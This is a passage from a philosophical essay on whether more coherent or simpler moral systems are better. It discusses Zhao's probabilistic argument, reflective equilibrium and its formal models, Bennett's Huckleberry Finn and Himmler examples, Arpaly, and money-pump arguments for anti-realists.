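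Philosophers also dispute whether this kind of reasoning works outside science. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, reviewed four accounts of why scientists should prefer theories that posit fewer things. He found that none extended naturally to the debates about whether everything is physical and whether abstract objects exist. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, replied that the reasons do carry over. According to Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, Sober himself reached a negative conclusion about philosophy in the same book from which Zhao takes his argument. Huemer's result doesn't refute Zhao, because Huemer's two cases concern how many kinds of thing exist and Zhao's concerns how many basic duties there are. But it does mean that Zhao can't simply cite the success of simple theories in physics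 and has to rely on his own calculation, with its assumptions about duties and features.

### Why Ross and Huemer disagree

The single principle has fitted every judgement so far, but real principles rarely do. If suffering is all that matters, breaking a promise to a dead man isn't wrong when nobody will ever find out, yet many people think it is. Zhao says that realists must then weigh the principle's simplicity against their confidence in the judgements it contradicts.

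The example of ten duties and four features can show how much depends on this confidence. Suppose each of our ten judgements has the same chance of being correct, and that we start with even odds. For each judgement that the principle gets right, we multiply its odds by the chance that a judgement is correct. For each one it gets wrong, we multiply by the chance that a judgement is mistaken. (The other three candidate features fit so badly that we can ignore them. The pluralist's figure stays at 1/1,024, because he regarded every pattern of facts as equally likely.)

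| Judgements the principle contradicts | Each judgement 90% reliable | Each judgement 99% reliable | Each judgement 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 to 1 for one principle | 232 to 1 for one principle | 253 to 1 for one principle |
| One | 10 to 1 for one principle | 2.3 to 1 for one principle | 4 to 1 for separate duties |
| Two | roughly even | 42 to 1 for separate duties | about 3,900 to 1 for separate duties |

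Ross belongs on the right of this table. He thought that a sufficiently mature person who considers the basic duties can see that they are duties, and he called this "self-evident just as a mathematical axiom". For someone so confident, one clear conflict with a judgement is enough to reject a simple theory. Huemer, who thinks that many ordinary moral judgements come from bias, belongs on the left. Both are robust realists, and they could accept the same calculation yet disagree about whether to overhaul common morality.

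Zhao adds that realists also differ in how simple they expect morality to be. Moral naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations of them because they have found simple explanations elsewhere in nature. Non-naturalists, who think moral facts are separate from the natural world, have less reason to expect simplicity. Many of them are particularists, who reject unified moral theories.

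Huemer gives special weight to what he calls formal intuitions, which aren't about whether any particular thing is good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive, the assumption that Temkin questioned in the puzzle of the three worlds. Another is that if each of two acts is wrong, it is wrong to do both. Huemer thinks that culture, emotion and evolution are unlikely to have produced such abstract convictions, and he uses them to challenge common morality.

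Most people think it is sometimes wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit. Suppose one act would harm Ann by 1 and benefit Ben by 2, a second would harm Ben by 1 and benefit Ann by 2, and each act is wrong for this reason. If someone does both, Ann and Ben are each better off by 1, and it's hard to see what is wrong with that. But the formal principle implies that doing both is wrong, since each act is wrong.

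Huemer allows that a defender of common morality has several replies. She could insist that it is wrong to do both acts, or say that the second harm is no longer objectionable once the first act is done. She could also reject the formal principle, and someone as sure of ordinary duties as Ross might well prefer to. Both she and Huemer want to avoid the contradiction, but they disagree about which belief is most likely to be false.

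### What a quasi-realist would need

A quasi-realist may also hope to use Zhao's argument. She can make it without mentioning moral facts, by saying that injury, broken promises and ingratitude are more likely to all be wrong if one principle lies behind them. But she thinks moral judgements express attitudes, so she has to explain what it is to be 70% confident in an attitude.

Zhao takes one difficulty from the philosopher Michael Smith. Non-cognitivists use the strength of a person's disapproval to explain how seriously wrong that person thinks an act is, so they can't also use it to explain how confident the person is. A man can be certain, for example, that taking a colleague's pen is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is very wrong. Nicholas Makins has suggested that confidence might correspond to how free of ambivalence a person's attitudes are.

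Zhao thinks this isn't enough even if it works. His argument needs conditional confidence, which here means how confident the man should be that breaking promises is wrong, supposing that a single principle explains all wrongness. It is unclear what it would mean for the man to be more or less ambivalent about one thing supposing another, or why his ambivalence should follow Bayes' rule, which is a rule for degrees of belief.

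Zhao doesn't claim to have shown that quasi-realists can't solve these problems. Quasi-realists need an account of moral uncertainty anyway, because people are often unsure what is right and often reason about what would be wrong if something else were. If quasi-realists could explain this reasoning in terms of probabilities, they could probably use Zhao's argument too. Until then, the argument is mainly available to realists.

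### Blank answers can't be wrong

Sayre-McCord comes close to the opposite conclusion in his paper on moral theorizing. He argues that if one of our theories is coherent, in his strict sense that includes completeness, this is overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. His argument has four steps.

1. The true moral theory is coherent.
2. Any moral theory that we develop will differ from the true one, because we are bound to get something wrong.
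3. Any two different coherent theories of the same subject conflict.
4. So any coherent theory that we develop will conflict with the true one.

Step 1 is an assumption that Sayre-McCord thinks almost all moral theorists share, and step 2 is ordinary modesty. Step 3 depends on completeness. If two different theories both answer every question, they must answer at least one differently. Sayre-McCord counts a difference in reasons as a difference in answers, because he thinks morality requires people to act rightly for the right reasons. For example, a judge who takes a bribe to convict a man has still acted wrongly if the man turns out to be guilty.

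The argument may not apply to a theory that is consistent but incomplete. Suppose a woman believes that torture is wrong and that promises are binding, but has no settled view about what people owe animals. Her theory differs from the true one but may not conflict with it. An inconsistent theory can't avoid conflict in this way, because it gives conflicting instructions and so conflicts with every theory, including the true one. Sayre-McCord concludes that we should require consistency of our working theories, but not coherence.

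Sayre-McCord's main target is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people have a responsibility to fit the judgements they act on into a coherent programme. Sayre-McCord compares this with physics when there was evidence both that light is a wave and that it consists of particles. If physicists had been required to be coherent, they would have had to pick one theory and stick to it, even though neither accounted for all the evidence. They could have kept both if they only had to be consistent, as long as they restricted each theory enough to avoid a contradiction.

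So any complete theory we produce will almost certainly conflict with the truth somewhere, but it may still be closer to the truth than a less complete one. Suppose an ethics exam has 100 questions. One candidate answers all of them and gets 95 right. Another answers only ten, all correctly. Only the first candidate has said anything false, but she has also said far more that is true. If all that mattered were avoiding conflict with the truth, no paper could be better than a blank one. If each correct answer earns one point, the second candidate does better only if each mistake loses more than 17 points.

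Sayre-McCord could reply that no moral theorist gets 95 out of 100. He thinks the fully coherent justifications available to us are "patently inadequate to the complexities of moral life". A person who has to answer every question will often guess. If her guesses are right half the time, and she loses more for a wrong answer than she gains for a right one, she would do better, on average, to leave those questions blank.

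The same scoring gives him a better reason to require consistency than the one he offers. His reason is that an inconsistent theory is certain to conflict with the truth, but so is the woman with 101 claims, and she is right about nearly everything. Someone who believes both that lying is always wrong and that it isn't has one correct answer and one mistake. If mistakes count for more than correct answers, withdrawing both claims improves that person's score. So someone who cares more about avoiding error than about having an opinion on everything has a reason to remove contradictions and a reason not to fill every gap. The scoring ignores the fact that a mistake about slavery matters more than one about table manners, but weighting claims by importance wouldn't change this reasoning.

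People can't always leave a moral question unanswered. A nurse has to decide whether to tell a patient the diagnosis, even if she has no theory that covers the case. Sayre-McCord allows her to rely on consistent and plausible principles, even if she can't say exactly why one outweighs another. He also thinks it reasonable to pursue coherence in the hope that this will lead to better theories, but he denies that our theories are better because they are coherent. If "better" means "more likely to be true", he rejects the ranking claim except for the part about consistency.

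### What kind of truth these arguments need

Each of these arguments presupposes moral truths that a system can match or miss, but those truths needn't be independent of human attitudes. Sayre-McCord makes the point with a view he calls conventional objectivism. On this view, an act is right in a community if it follows from the best coherent justification of the community's practices and principles. Communities with different practices may have different true moralities, but people can still be wrong about their own community's morality. A member who constructs a complete theory of it will almost certainly get something wrong, so the argument against coherence applies to her as well. Zhao's realism is just as broad, so both arguments presuppose only minimal moral realism.

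What the arguments imply depends partly on what makes moral claims true. A constructivist who thinks moral truth depends on human values has little reason to expect it to be simple, since human values have many sources and nobody designed them to fit together. She can accept Zhao's calculation and still give a single principle a low initial probability. Huemer argues that only someone who believes in moral truths independent of our attitudes can reject a large part of common morality as biased, because there must be something that a bias leads people away from. A constructivist can answer that her biases lead her away from what she would value if she thought clearly and knew the facts. How much of common morality she should reject depends on how far those values differ from her present ones.

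Philosophers don't always notice that they are assuming there are moral truths. Joe Carlsmith compares the usual method in ethics to fitting a curve to data. The theorist treats intuitions as imperfect evidence of the true principles, assumes that those principles are consistent, and balances their elegance against how well they fit the intuitions. Carlsmith observes that anti-realists often work this way too, although the method makes most sense if there are true principles to find. An error theorist denies that there are any, so although she may still want to make her moral system consistent, she can't expect this to bring her closer to knowing what her duties are.

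## What a coherent system inherits from its starting points

Reflective equilibrium is philosophers' usual name for the method that Carlsmith compares to curve-fitting. The method is the standard way of making a moral system coherent, and people can follow it whether or not they expect it to lead to moral truth. The quality of the result depends heavily on the judgements they start with.

### Adjusting in both directions

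Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to explain how anyone could justify a rule of inference. He argued that people test rules against the particular inferences they accept, test those inferences against the rules, and give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend his principles of justice.

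1. A person collects her considered judgements, the moral judgements she makes with confidence under good conditions. Rawls left out those she makes hesitantly, when she is upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain.
2. She looks for principles that would account for these judgements.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one of them. She may revise any principle or judgement, however sure of it she was at first.
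4. She goes back and forth until they fit each other and she no longer wants to change anything.

Norman Daniels gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people start out thinking that age, like race, is morally irrelevant, so that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, but people don't change race. If a health service always favours the young, each person gets a larger share early in life and a smaller share later, and nobody need end up with less than anyone else. They may then decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable, a conclusion they didn't expect at the start.

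A person who compares only her judgements about cases with the principles that cover them reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium. A utilitarian and a libertarian can each reach one, and the method gives neither a reason to change their view. Rawls therefore thought philosophers should aim for a wide reflective equilibrium, an idea Daniels developed in a 1979 paper. To reach it, she must also consider the arguments for rival moral theories and draw on background theories about, for example, how societies work and where moral judgements come from. If she learns that people judge the same case differently depending on which case they heard before it, she has a reason to distrust some of her own judgements, even if they fit together perfectly.

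### The man who thinks he must kill at random

Richard Brandt thought that reflective equilibrium amounted to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Philosophers call this the garbage-in, garbage-out objection. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a version of it about logic in 1980. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy of thinking that black is more likely after a run of reds at roulette. Some might also accept a general rule that licenses this inference. Their rule and their inferences would then be in equilibrium, but the inferences would still be mistaken.

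In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He could make this judgement calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from it, so Rawls's conditions wouldn't exclude it. If he then follows the method of reflective equilibrium without mistakes, he may arrive at a coherent system that still requires random killing. Kelly and McGrath think his belief would be unreasonable, and conclude that reaching reflective equilibrium isn't enough to make a moral belief reasonable.

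A defender of the method could restrict it to starting judgements that are reasonable in their own right. That would exclude the random killer, but Kelly and McGrath reply that the important part of the inquiry would then come before the method begins. We would need to know why it is reasonable to start from the judgement that random killing is wrong, and we can't learn this by checking how well that judgement fits with others.

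### Why trust any starting point?

T. M. Scanlon thinks people have reason to believe what seems true to them when they think about a subject under the right conditions, as long as they have no apparent reason to doubt it. *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer 2019) quotes Scanlon's 2014 remark and defends reflective equilibrium with a similar principle, Huemer's phenomenal conservatism. If something seems true to a person, according to this principle, she has some justification for believing it, which she may lose if she discovers a reason for doubt. A woman who remembers parking her car in the garage is justified in believing it is there, unless she also remembers lending it to someone.

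As Ellis and McBrayer use the principle, a person should start with whatever seems true to her. If two judgements conflict, she should keep the one that seems more strongly true, other things being equal. They suggest imagining that each judgement has a strength between 0 and 1. Someone who believes at strength 0.8 that it is always wrong to harm a child, and at 0.6 that it was permissible to bomb Hiroshima, should give up the belief about Hiroshima. If the two judgements are equally strong and fit equally well with everything else she believes, her choice between them is arbitrary.

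This defence answers the charge that the method starts from an arbitrary place, but it may also justify the random killer. If it seems obvious to him that he must kill, and nothing else he believes counts strongly enough against it, he has followed the method correctly. Ellis and McBrayer accept that what seems true may be false, and say that scientists trapped in a simulated world would have justified but false beliefs. So their defence concerns whether a person has reasoned well from how things seem to her, and someone who has done so can still have an appalling morality.

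Beisbart and Brun also deny that we should expect a method of justification to turn bad judgements into good ones. But they think we can reasonably expect it to help people find judgements that are unjustified by their own standards, and they describe a version that does more than put existing judgements in order. A gambler who accepts probability theory has to give up the gambler's fallacy, because this background theory conflicts with it. The method can also fail to produce an equilibrium, and then it gives the person's bad judgements no support.

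On their version, a position has to meet four conditions:

- It is coherent, both internally and with background theories.
- It serves the person's aims in theorising, such as simplicity and wide scope.
- It respects her starting judgements, at least enough that she hasn't changed the subject. Someone who ends up denying that promises have any force has hardly produced a theory of promises.
- Some of its judgements are credible independently of how well they fit with the rest.

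The last condition separates Beisbart and Brun from coherentists, who hold that coherence alone justifies beliefs. Beisbart and Brun accept that coherence, like the agreement between Huemer's witnesses, can increase credibility but can't create it from nothing. They leave it to other theories to explain which judgements have credibility to begin with, and assume that people can recognise it reasonably well. Kelly and McGrath could say that this again leaves out the most important part. Beisbart and Brun would answer that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to make a similar assumption.

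They also say that the method aims at understanding a subject through a theory, and that justifying a position by this method need not make it more likely to be true. A moral anti-realist might share that aim, but she would have to explain what it means for a moral judgement to be credible on its own if it isn't true. Without that explanation, she has only the conditions about coherence, theoretical aims and respect for starting judgements, and the random killer could meet all of those.

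### Putting the method on a computer

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium are too vague for anyone to calculate where it leads, so Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can conflict, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles, and it must be fully consistent.

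The model scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways. "Account" measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. "Systematicity" is higher if the theory draws many conclusions from few principles. "Faithfulness" is lower if she has denied or dropped commitments she started with, though she can add new ones without penalty. The overall score is a weighted sum:

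score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. The computer first finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that the score never falls. But it can stop at a position that isn't the best available, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time.

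The test of the model used a topic with seven sentences and their negations, and four sets of starting commitments. It was meant as a proof of concept, to show that the method can be stated consistently, so it doesn't measure how often people would end up agreeing. The sentences have logical relations, such as the first implying the third, but no subject matter. The scores would be the same whether the first sentence condemned slavery or defended it, as long as those relations didn't change. The model has no separate score for credibility, so nothing in it favours a decent starting point over a vicious one.

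A simplified example, with only two possible theories, shows what can follow. Suppose the people of a slaveholding town each answer five questions, such as whether one may sell a slave's child and whether one may help a slave escape. According to one theory, everyone's interests count equally, and according to the other only the masters' interests count. The theories give opposite answers to all five questions. Each person starts with some humane answers and some harsh ones, adopts the theory that agrees with more of them, and then changes the others to fit. (In terms of the model, account matters more to them than faithfulness.)

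There are 32 possible sets of starting answers. The 16 with at least three humane answers lead to the egalitarian theory, and the other 16 lead to the masters' theory. If all 32 are equally common, the chance that two people picked at random agree on all five questions rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2 once they adopt these theories. But any two who don't fully agree now disagree about everything, so the average pair agrees on two and a half questions both before and after adopting a theory. Two people who differed on only one question, where one gave three humane answers and the other gave two of the same three, end up differing on all five.

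Real people have more than two theories to choose from, and they can add exceptions if they accept a less simple theory. Still, the larger simulations also suggest that the method reduces disagreement without removing it. When researchers ran the 2021 model with agents who started from different commitments, the agents came to agree more but did not all reach the same position. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of her own. They found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the agents deliberate. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the 2021 model with three variants and concluded that the best choice among them depends on the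 context.

Beisbart and Brun don't regard different end points as a defect. People who start with different evidence can be justified in believing different things, and even one person could reach different positions depending on the order in which she resolves her conflicts. They add that if she learns that another careful person has reached a different equilibrium, she has a reason to re-examine her own. This is a good defence of the method as an account of justification, but it does less to support the hope that coherence would make a morality better, since the two neighbours in the slaveholding town have become equally coherent and one of them now approves of selling children.

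### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

Jonathan Bennett, who asked what is so bad about inconsistency, also wrote about people whose moral principles conflict with their sympathies. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), he discusses an episode from Mark Twain's novel in which Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim expects to be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he thinks of Jim as the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He is shocked when Jim says he plans to get his children out of slavery too, if necessary by stealing them from a man Huck doesn't even know.

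Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth and can't, so he says the man is white. He thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right. He doesn't conclude that his principles were wrong, but decides that in future he won't bother about right and wrong.

Huck's principles are consistent with each other, but they conflict with a feeling for which he has no principle. If he expressed that feeling as a judgement that it would be wrong to betray Jim, his moral system would be inconsistent, and he could repair it in two ways. He could decide that nobody can own Jim, or he could keep his views about property, dismiss his feeling as a weakness, and hand Jim over. Both would make him coherent, but the second would require him to change less of what he had learned.

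Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims and overrode it for the sake of his principles. In a speech at Posen in 1943, Himmler told SS generals that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together. He said that they had endured this and, apart from some cases of weakness, remained decent, and that it had made them hard. He spoke of pity as something a person with a difficult duty has to overcome, much as Huck thought of his own failure to report Jim.

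In the same speech, Himmler complained about Germans who supported the extermination of the Jews but each asked for an exception for one decent Jew they knew. Himmler was right that they were inconsistent. They could have resolved the inconsistency by extending the exception to all Jews, but he wanted them to resolve it by dropping the exception.

Bennett also discusses the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who preached that God was right to torment sinners for ever and that the saved would not grieve for them. Bennett could find no sign that Edwards, unlike Himmler, felt sympathy that conflicted with his principles, and he judged Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's. A reader may well disagree with that ranking, since Edwards killed nobody, but the example still shows that a person can be free of inner conflict because he has lost, or never had, the feelings that would have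 conflicted with his principles.

When Bennett calls a morality bad, he means that he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he doesn't claim he can prove that his own are better. He advises people to check their principles against their sympathies, without always following them. A father may feel sorry for his son and still rightly take him to the dentist. This comes close to recommending reflective equilibrium with sympathies among the starting points. It might have helped Huck. But the advice works only for someone who still has the sympathies and treats them as a reason to doubt his principles, rather than as a test of his strength, as Himmler did.

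### Acting against one's own judgement

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly rejects two views that someone who admires what Huck did could still hold: that he was irrational to do it, and that he was merely lucky to have a weak will.

Arpaly gives the example of Emily, a chemistry doctoral student who firmly believes that she ought to finish her degree. Emily is restless and unhappy in the programme. These feelings respond to good evidence that it doesn't suit her talents or character, although she has never put this evidence together. One day she leaves, and thinks that she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that Emily acts more rationally by leaving than by staying, because her feelings respond to her reasons better than her considered judgement does. A person's judgement about what she ought to do is itself a belief, and she can form it badly.

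Arpaly treats Huck in a similar way. On the raft, Huck has talked with Jim and seen that Jim has hopes and fears like his own. He has come to see Jim as a person, though he would never say so and has no theory that would allow it. When Huck finds that he can't report Jim, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is what makes it wrong to betray him. So Huck deserves moral credit for what he does, even though he believes that he is doing wrong. He would deserve none if he had failed to report Jim out of laziness.

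One objection is that Huck's experience feels, from the inside, just like ordinary weakness of will. A man who breaks his diet also finds that he can't do what he thinks he should, and he would be glad to hear that his appetite was wiser than his judgement. Arpaly can reply that she is explaining when people act rationally, not advising anyone to act against their best judgement. She can also accept that Huck has a fault, since his judgement and his action conflict, and a fully rational person would have had a better judgement to act on. She claims that, given the judgement he actually has, he does better by acting against it.

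If Arpaly is right, coherence between a person's principles and actions can be worth having but still be the wrong aim until the principles improve. If Huck had reported Jim, he would have acted consistently with his principles, but betraying Jim would have been a worse fault than the inconsistency.

### What "other things equal" can still save

A defender of the ranking claim can say that none of these examples refutes it. When Himmler's listeners dropped their exceptions, their morality changed in content as well as in coherence, so other things were not equal.

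The reply is correct, but it preserves very little of the claim if "better" means that a system leads people to act morally better. To test the claim, we would need two systems that differ in coherence but lead to the same actions. Suppose two men behave identically in every situation they ever meet, but one has contradictory beliefs about a case that never arises. Neither man's morality leads him to act better than the other's. If coherence does change what someone does, whether the change is an improvement depends on what he now does, as it did with Huck.

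The claim could instead be that people who make their moral systems coherent usually act better as a result. We can work out when this would be true in the slaveholding town. Suppose each of a person's five starting answers has the same chance of being humane, independently of the others. After she adopts the theory that fits most of them and changes the rest, her answers are either all humane or all harsh.

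| Chance that each starting answer is humane | Average share of humane answers after she makes them coherent |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Coherence makes people with mostly good judgements better on average and people with mostly bad judgements worse. The effect would be smaller if her answers tended to be right or wrong together, for example because she learned them all from the same teacher, since she would then have fewer exceptions to remove. She also might not go with the majority. If the one humane answer she started with seemed far more certain to her than the four harsh ones, she might keep it and give up the others, as Ellis and McBrayer would advise. Strong sympathies can therefore correct a person whose other views are mostly bad, provided she counts them as judgements.

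The value of coherence, like that of courage and self-control, depends on the principles it serves. Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes. If people's principles are mostly decent, it is reasonable to prefer the coherent ones and to expect them to be kind in cases where others make excuses. But anyone who has to live under a tyrant should hope that he is inconsistent.

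In this sense of "better", the ranking claim holds only for moral systems that are already good enough by the standards of whoever is ranking them. A convinced slaveholder can apply the same restriction. By his standards the masters' theory is the good one, and he'll be pleased to see his neighbours become coherent if it means they stop helping slaves escape.

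## Reasons to want coherence if there is no moral truth

The question of what is so bad about inconsistency, if no morality is true, comes from Bennett (1995), in *The Act Itself*.

Bennett (1993) argued in *The Necessity of Moral Judgments* that moral judgements can be inconsistent even if there is no moral truth. He thought that a person who makes a moral judgement expresses an attitude and instructs herself or others to act in a certain way, and that neither the attitude nor the instruction is true or false. But one person's attitude to an act can conflict with another's, and Bennett thought people care more about that conflict than about whether anyone has described their own attitude correctly. He also thought people could reason validly with such judgements. For example, a woman who condemns torture in all possible circumstances can infer that John did wrong from the fact that he tortured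 someone.

A person who denies moral truth can still recognise that a morality is inconsistent, for instance because nobody could follow all its instructions. But she needs a reason to mind the inconsistency, and since she can't appeal to truth, that reason will depend on something she wants. Some reasons support only consistency, while others might also support the simplicity and depth of a theory like utilitarianism.

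### Declining to systematise

Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, imagines someone who gives up on moral principles and does whatever she wants, or whatever seems reasonable, in each case. Suppose she thinks it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit. She also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. A realist would tell her that one of these claims must be false, but she doesn't care and buys the suit.

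Carlsmith considers several objections to her policy and finds that none of them is enough by itself:

- A slaveholder could have defended himself in the same way. But an anti-realist who says this has to explain in what sense the slaveholder's intuitions were wrong, and why systematising them would have put them right.
- Her values have no short description. In science this would be a drawback, because simpler theories are usually a better guide to the truth, but she doesn't think there is a truth here. Carlsmith also doubts that the trouble with slaveholders was that their values were too complicated.
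- She has no principles to fall back on in an unfamiliar case. She can answer that her intuitions cover most of the cases she meets, and that she will deal with the others when they come up.

He is stricter about outright contradictions. She can't both buy the suit and not buy it. And nobody, however little they care about consistency, can blame people who let nearby children drown, refrain from blaming people who buy suits, and still treat the two groups alike.

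The sequel, *Seeing more whole* (Carlsmith, 2023), tells a story that works just as well with the three worlds of Parfit's puzzle. On three successive days, a woman is asked about a different pair of worlds, and she gives the three verdicts that form the circle. On the fourth day she says that of course her preferences don't go in a circle. Each answer sounds sensible, but nobody could have all the preferences she claims. She may then laugh at other people's views about future generations for their awkward implications, mistakenly thinking that she holds a view with none.

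This gives her a reason to correct what she says about herself, if she wants to know what her policy is or to succeed in following it. It is less clearly a reason to have a more consistent morality. Her behaviour at any moment is already consistent, since she either buys the suit or doesn't. She can also have circular preferences, as long as she admits to them. She can choose A+ over A, B over A+ and A over B whenever someone offers her two of the three, so an objection to the circle needs a different basis.

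### A morality that gives no directions

The most obvious practical objection to an inconsistent morality is that it may leave people unsure what to do, as with the nurse whose principles both require and forbid telling a patient the diagnosis. Zhao reports a 1995 argument by Allan Gibbard that an inconsistent moral theory fails at its function because it doesn't offer clear guidance.

Someone who consults her morality to decide what to do has to care about this. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, points out that deliberation ends in an intention, and that doing something at a given time rules out not doing it then. The nurse's deliberation therefore can't end with her following both instructions.

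Her reason to want coherence applies only to cases she will face. If her principles contradict each other about what people owe to Martians, she loses nothing by leaving the contradiction unresolved. When her principles conflict over a case she does face, she could toss a coin or ask a colleague instead of revising them. Consistency also doesn't guarantee guidance, since a morality that permits everything is consistent and would leave her just as undecided about the patient.

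Zhao mainly asks whether usefulness could justify replacing ordinary morality with a simpler theory, and he raises three objections. One is that usefulness seems to be the wrong kind of reason. Someone who believes it is permissible to kill one person to save five does not justify that belief by saying that the theory behind it is easy to use.

Zhao also asks how much ordinary judgement a person should give up for a given gain in convenience. Realists can weigh simplicity against fit by how much each raises the probability that a theory is true. Anti-realists have no such common measure, so the practical argument leaves open the possibility that convenience counts only when two theories fit our judgements equally well. That would rule out a large-scale revision of morality. But the ranking claim is about systems that are otherwise equal, so its defender could accept that convenience only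 breaks ties.

Zhao's most detailed objection is that ordinary moral judgement is already easy. People usually know at once what they think, because they rely on quick, unconscious processes that psychologists call System 1. Most people see immediately that it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley, although philosophers still disagree about why. A utilitarian, by contrast, may have to work out the consequences of many possible acts before she knows what her simple principle requires, so utilitarians since Mill have advised people to use rules of thumb.

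This is a good objection to the idea that simple, deep theories are more convenient, but it does much less to defend contradictions. Zhao himself describes a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who felt equally bound to join the Resistance and to stay at home with his mother. The student could make both judgements instantly, but that didn't help him choose between them. Quick judgements can also change with the description of a case. People tend to regard a policy as safe if they hear that it has a 90% chance of success, and as risky if they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure. A minister who approves the policy after hearing the first description and cancels it after hearing the second wastes the work done in between.

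A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a practical reason that applies more to groups than to individuals. Many people would enjoy taking other people's things and would hate to lose their own. To live together without constant fights, they need a common rule about theft that is simple enough for everyone to remember and apply. This gives people who want to live together peacefully a reason to want shared rules that are consistent and moderately simple. The rules don't have to be good ones, since "Only the king may steal", one of the commenter's examples, would settle most disputes about property.

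### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose a machine is about to create world A, and the woman with circular preferences can pay to change the setting. She would pay more than 1 unit of money to satisfy any one of her preferences. A stranger makes her three offers, at 1 unit each.

| Offer | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Change A to A+ | The original 100 people gain, and 300 more have lives worth living | 1 |
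| Change A+ to B | Total and average welfare rise, and inequality disappears | 2 |
| Change B to A | Everyone alive has a life twice as good as anyone's in B | 3 |

After three trades the machine is set to A again and she is 3 units poorer. If the stranger keeps making offers, each further round costs her another 3 units. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument appeals to anti-realists because it doesn't depend on any moral truth, only on her not wanting to pay for nothing.

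She could escape by refusing the third offer, but she would then be stuck with B while preferring A. If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can do better. She knows that once she had B, she would pay to change it to A, so accepting the second offer would mean ending up with A. She prefers A+ to A, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has then paid 1 unit for a world that she likes better than the one she started with.

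Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes pumps designed for people who think ahead. One of this kind works as follows.

1. She can pay 1 unit for A, or continue without paying.
2. If she continues, she can have B for nothing, or continue again.
3. If she continues again, she can choose between A and A+, both for nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would choose A+. The second step is therefore in effect a choice between B and A+, and she would take B. So the first step is in effect a choice between A for 1 unit and B for nothing, and she pays for A. But she could have had A for nothing by continuing twice and then choosing it.

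She can escape this pump too if she can make a plan and stick to it. She can reach any of the three worlds without paying, so she decides which she would choose from all three and takes the steps that lead there. If she chooses A, she has to stick to her plan at the last step, when she will be tempted by A+. According to Carlsmith, Gustafsson's main objection is roughly that it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against one's later preferences.

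Carlsmith doesn't accept this. In a related discussion he mentions Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive, but by then he will prefer to keep his money. If the driver is good at reading people, a man who always follows his later preferences will die in the desert. Anyone who thinks he should be the kind of man who pays has to accept that a plan can be worth keeping even when one no longer prefers to. The woman with circular preferences can then keep her plan too. And if her anti-realism covers rationality as well as morality, she can ask why she should respect the rule "don't keep such plans" more than the rule "don't have circular preferences".

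Plans are less useful to someone who doesn't know which offers are coming. Carlsmith imagines a person who chooses chocolate over vanilla, learns that there is also strawberry, and pays to switch to vanilla. This looks odd because she has learned nothing new about chocolate or vanilla. It wouldn't look odd if she swapped a circus ticket for an opera ticket, then swapped back on hearing that her favourite singer was ill.

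Even so, going in a circle isn't always foolish. Carlsmith describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman prefers having a moderately happy child to having no child, but prefers having no child to having a very happy one who needs a very expensive operation. If she had a moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would be obliged to pay for it. She pays to become pregnant because she believes there is no such operation. She then learns that there is one, thinks it is too late to stop the pregnancy, and pays for the operation. Finally she learns that the pregnancy hasn't begun, and pays to avoid it. She has paid three times to end up where she started, and each payment seems reasonable.

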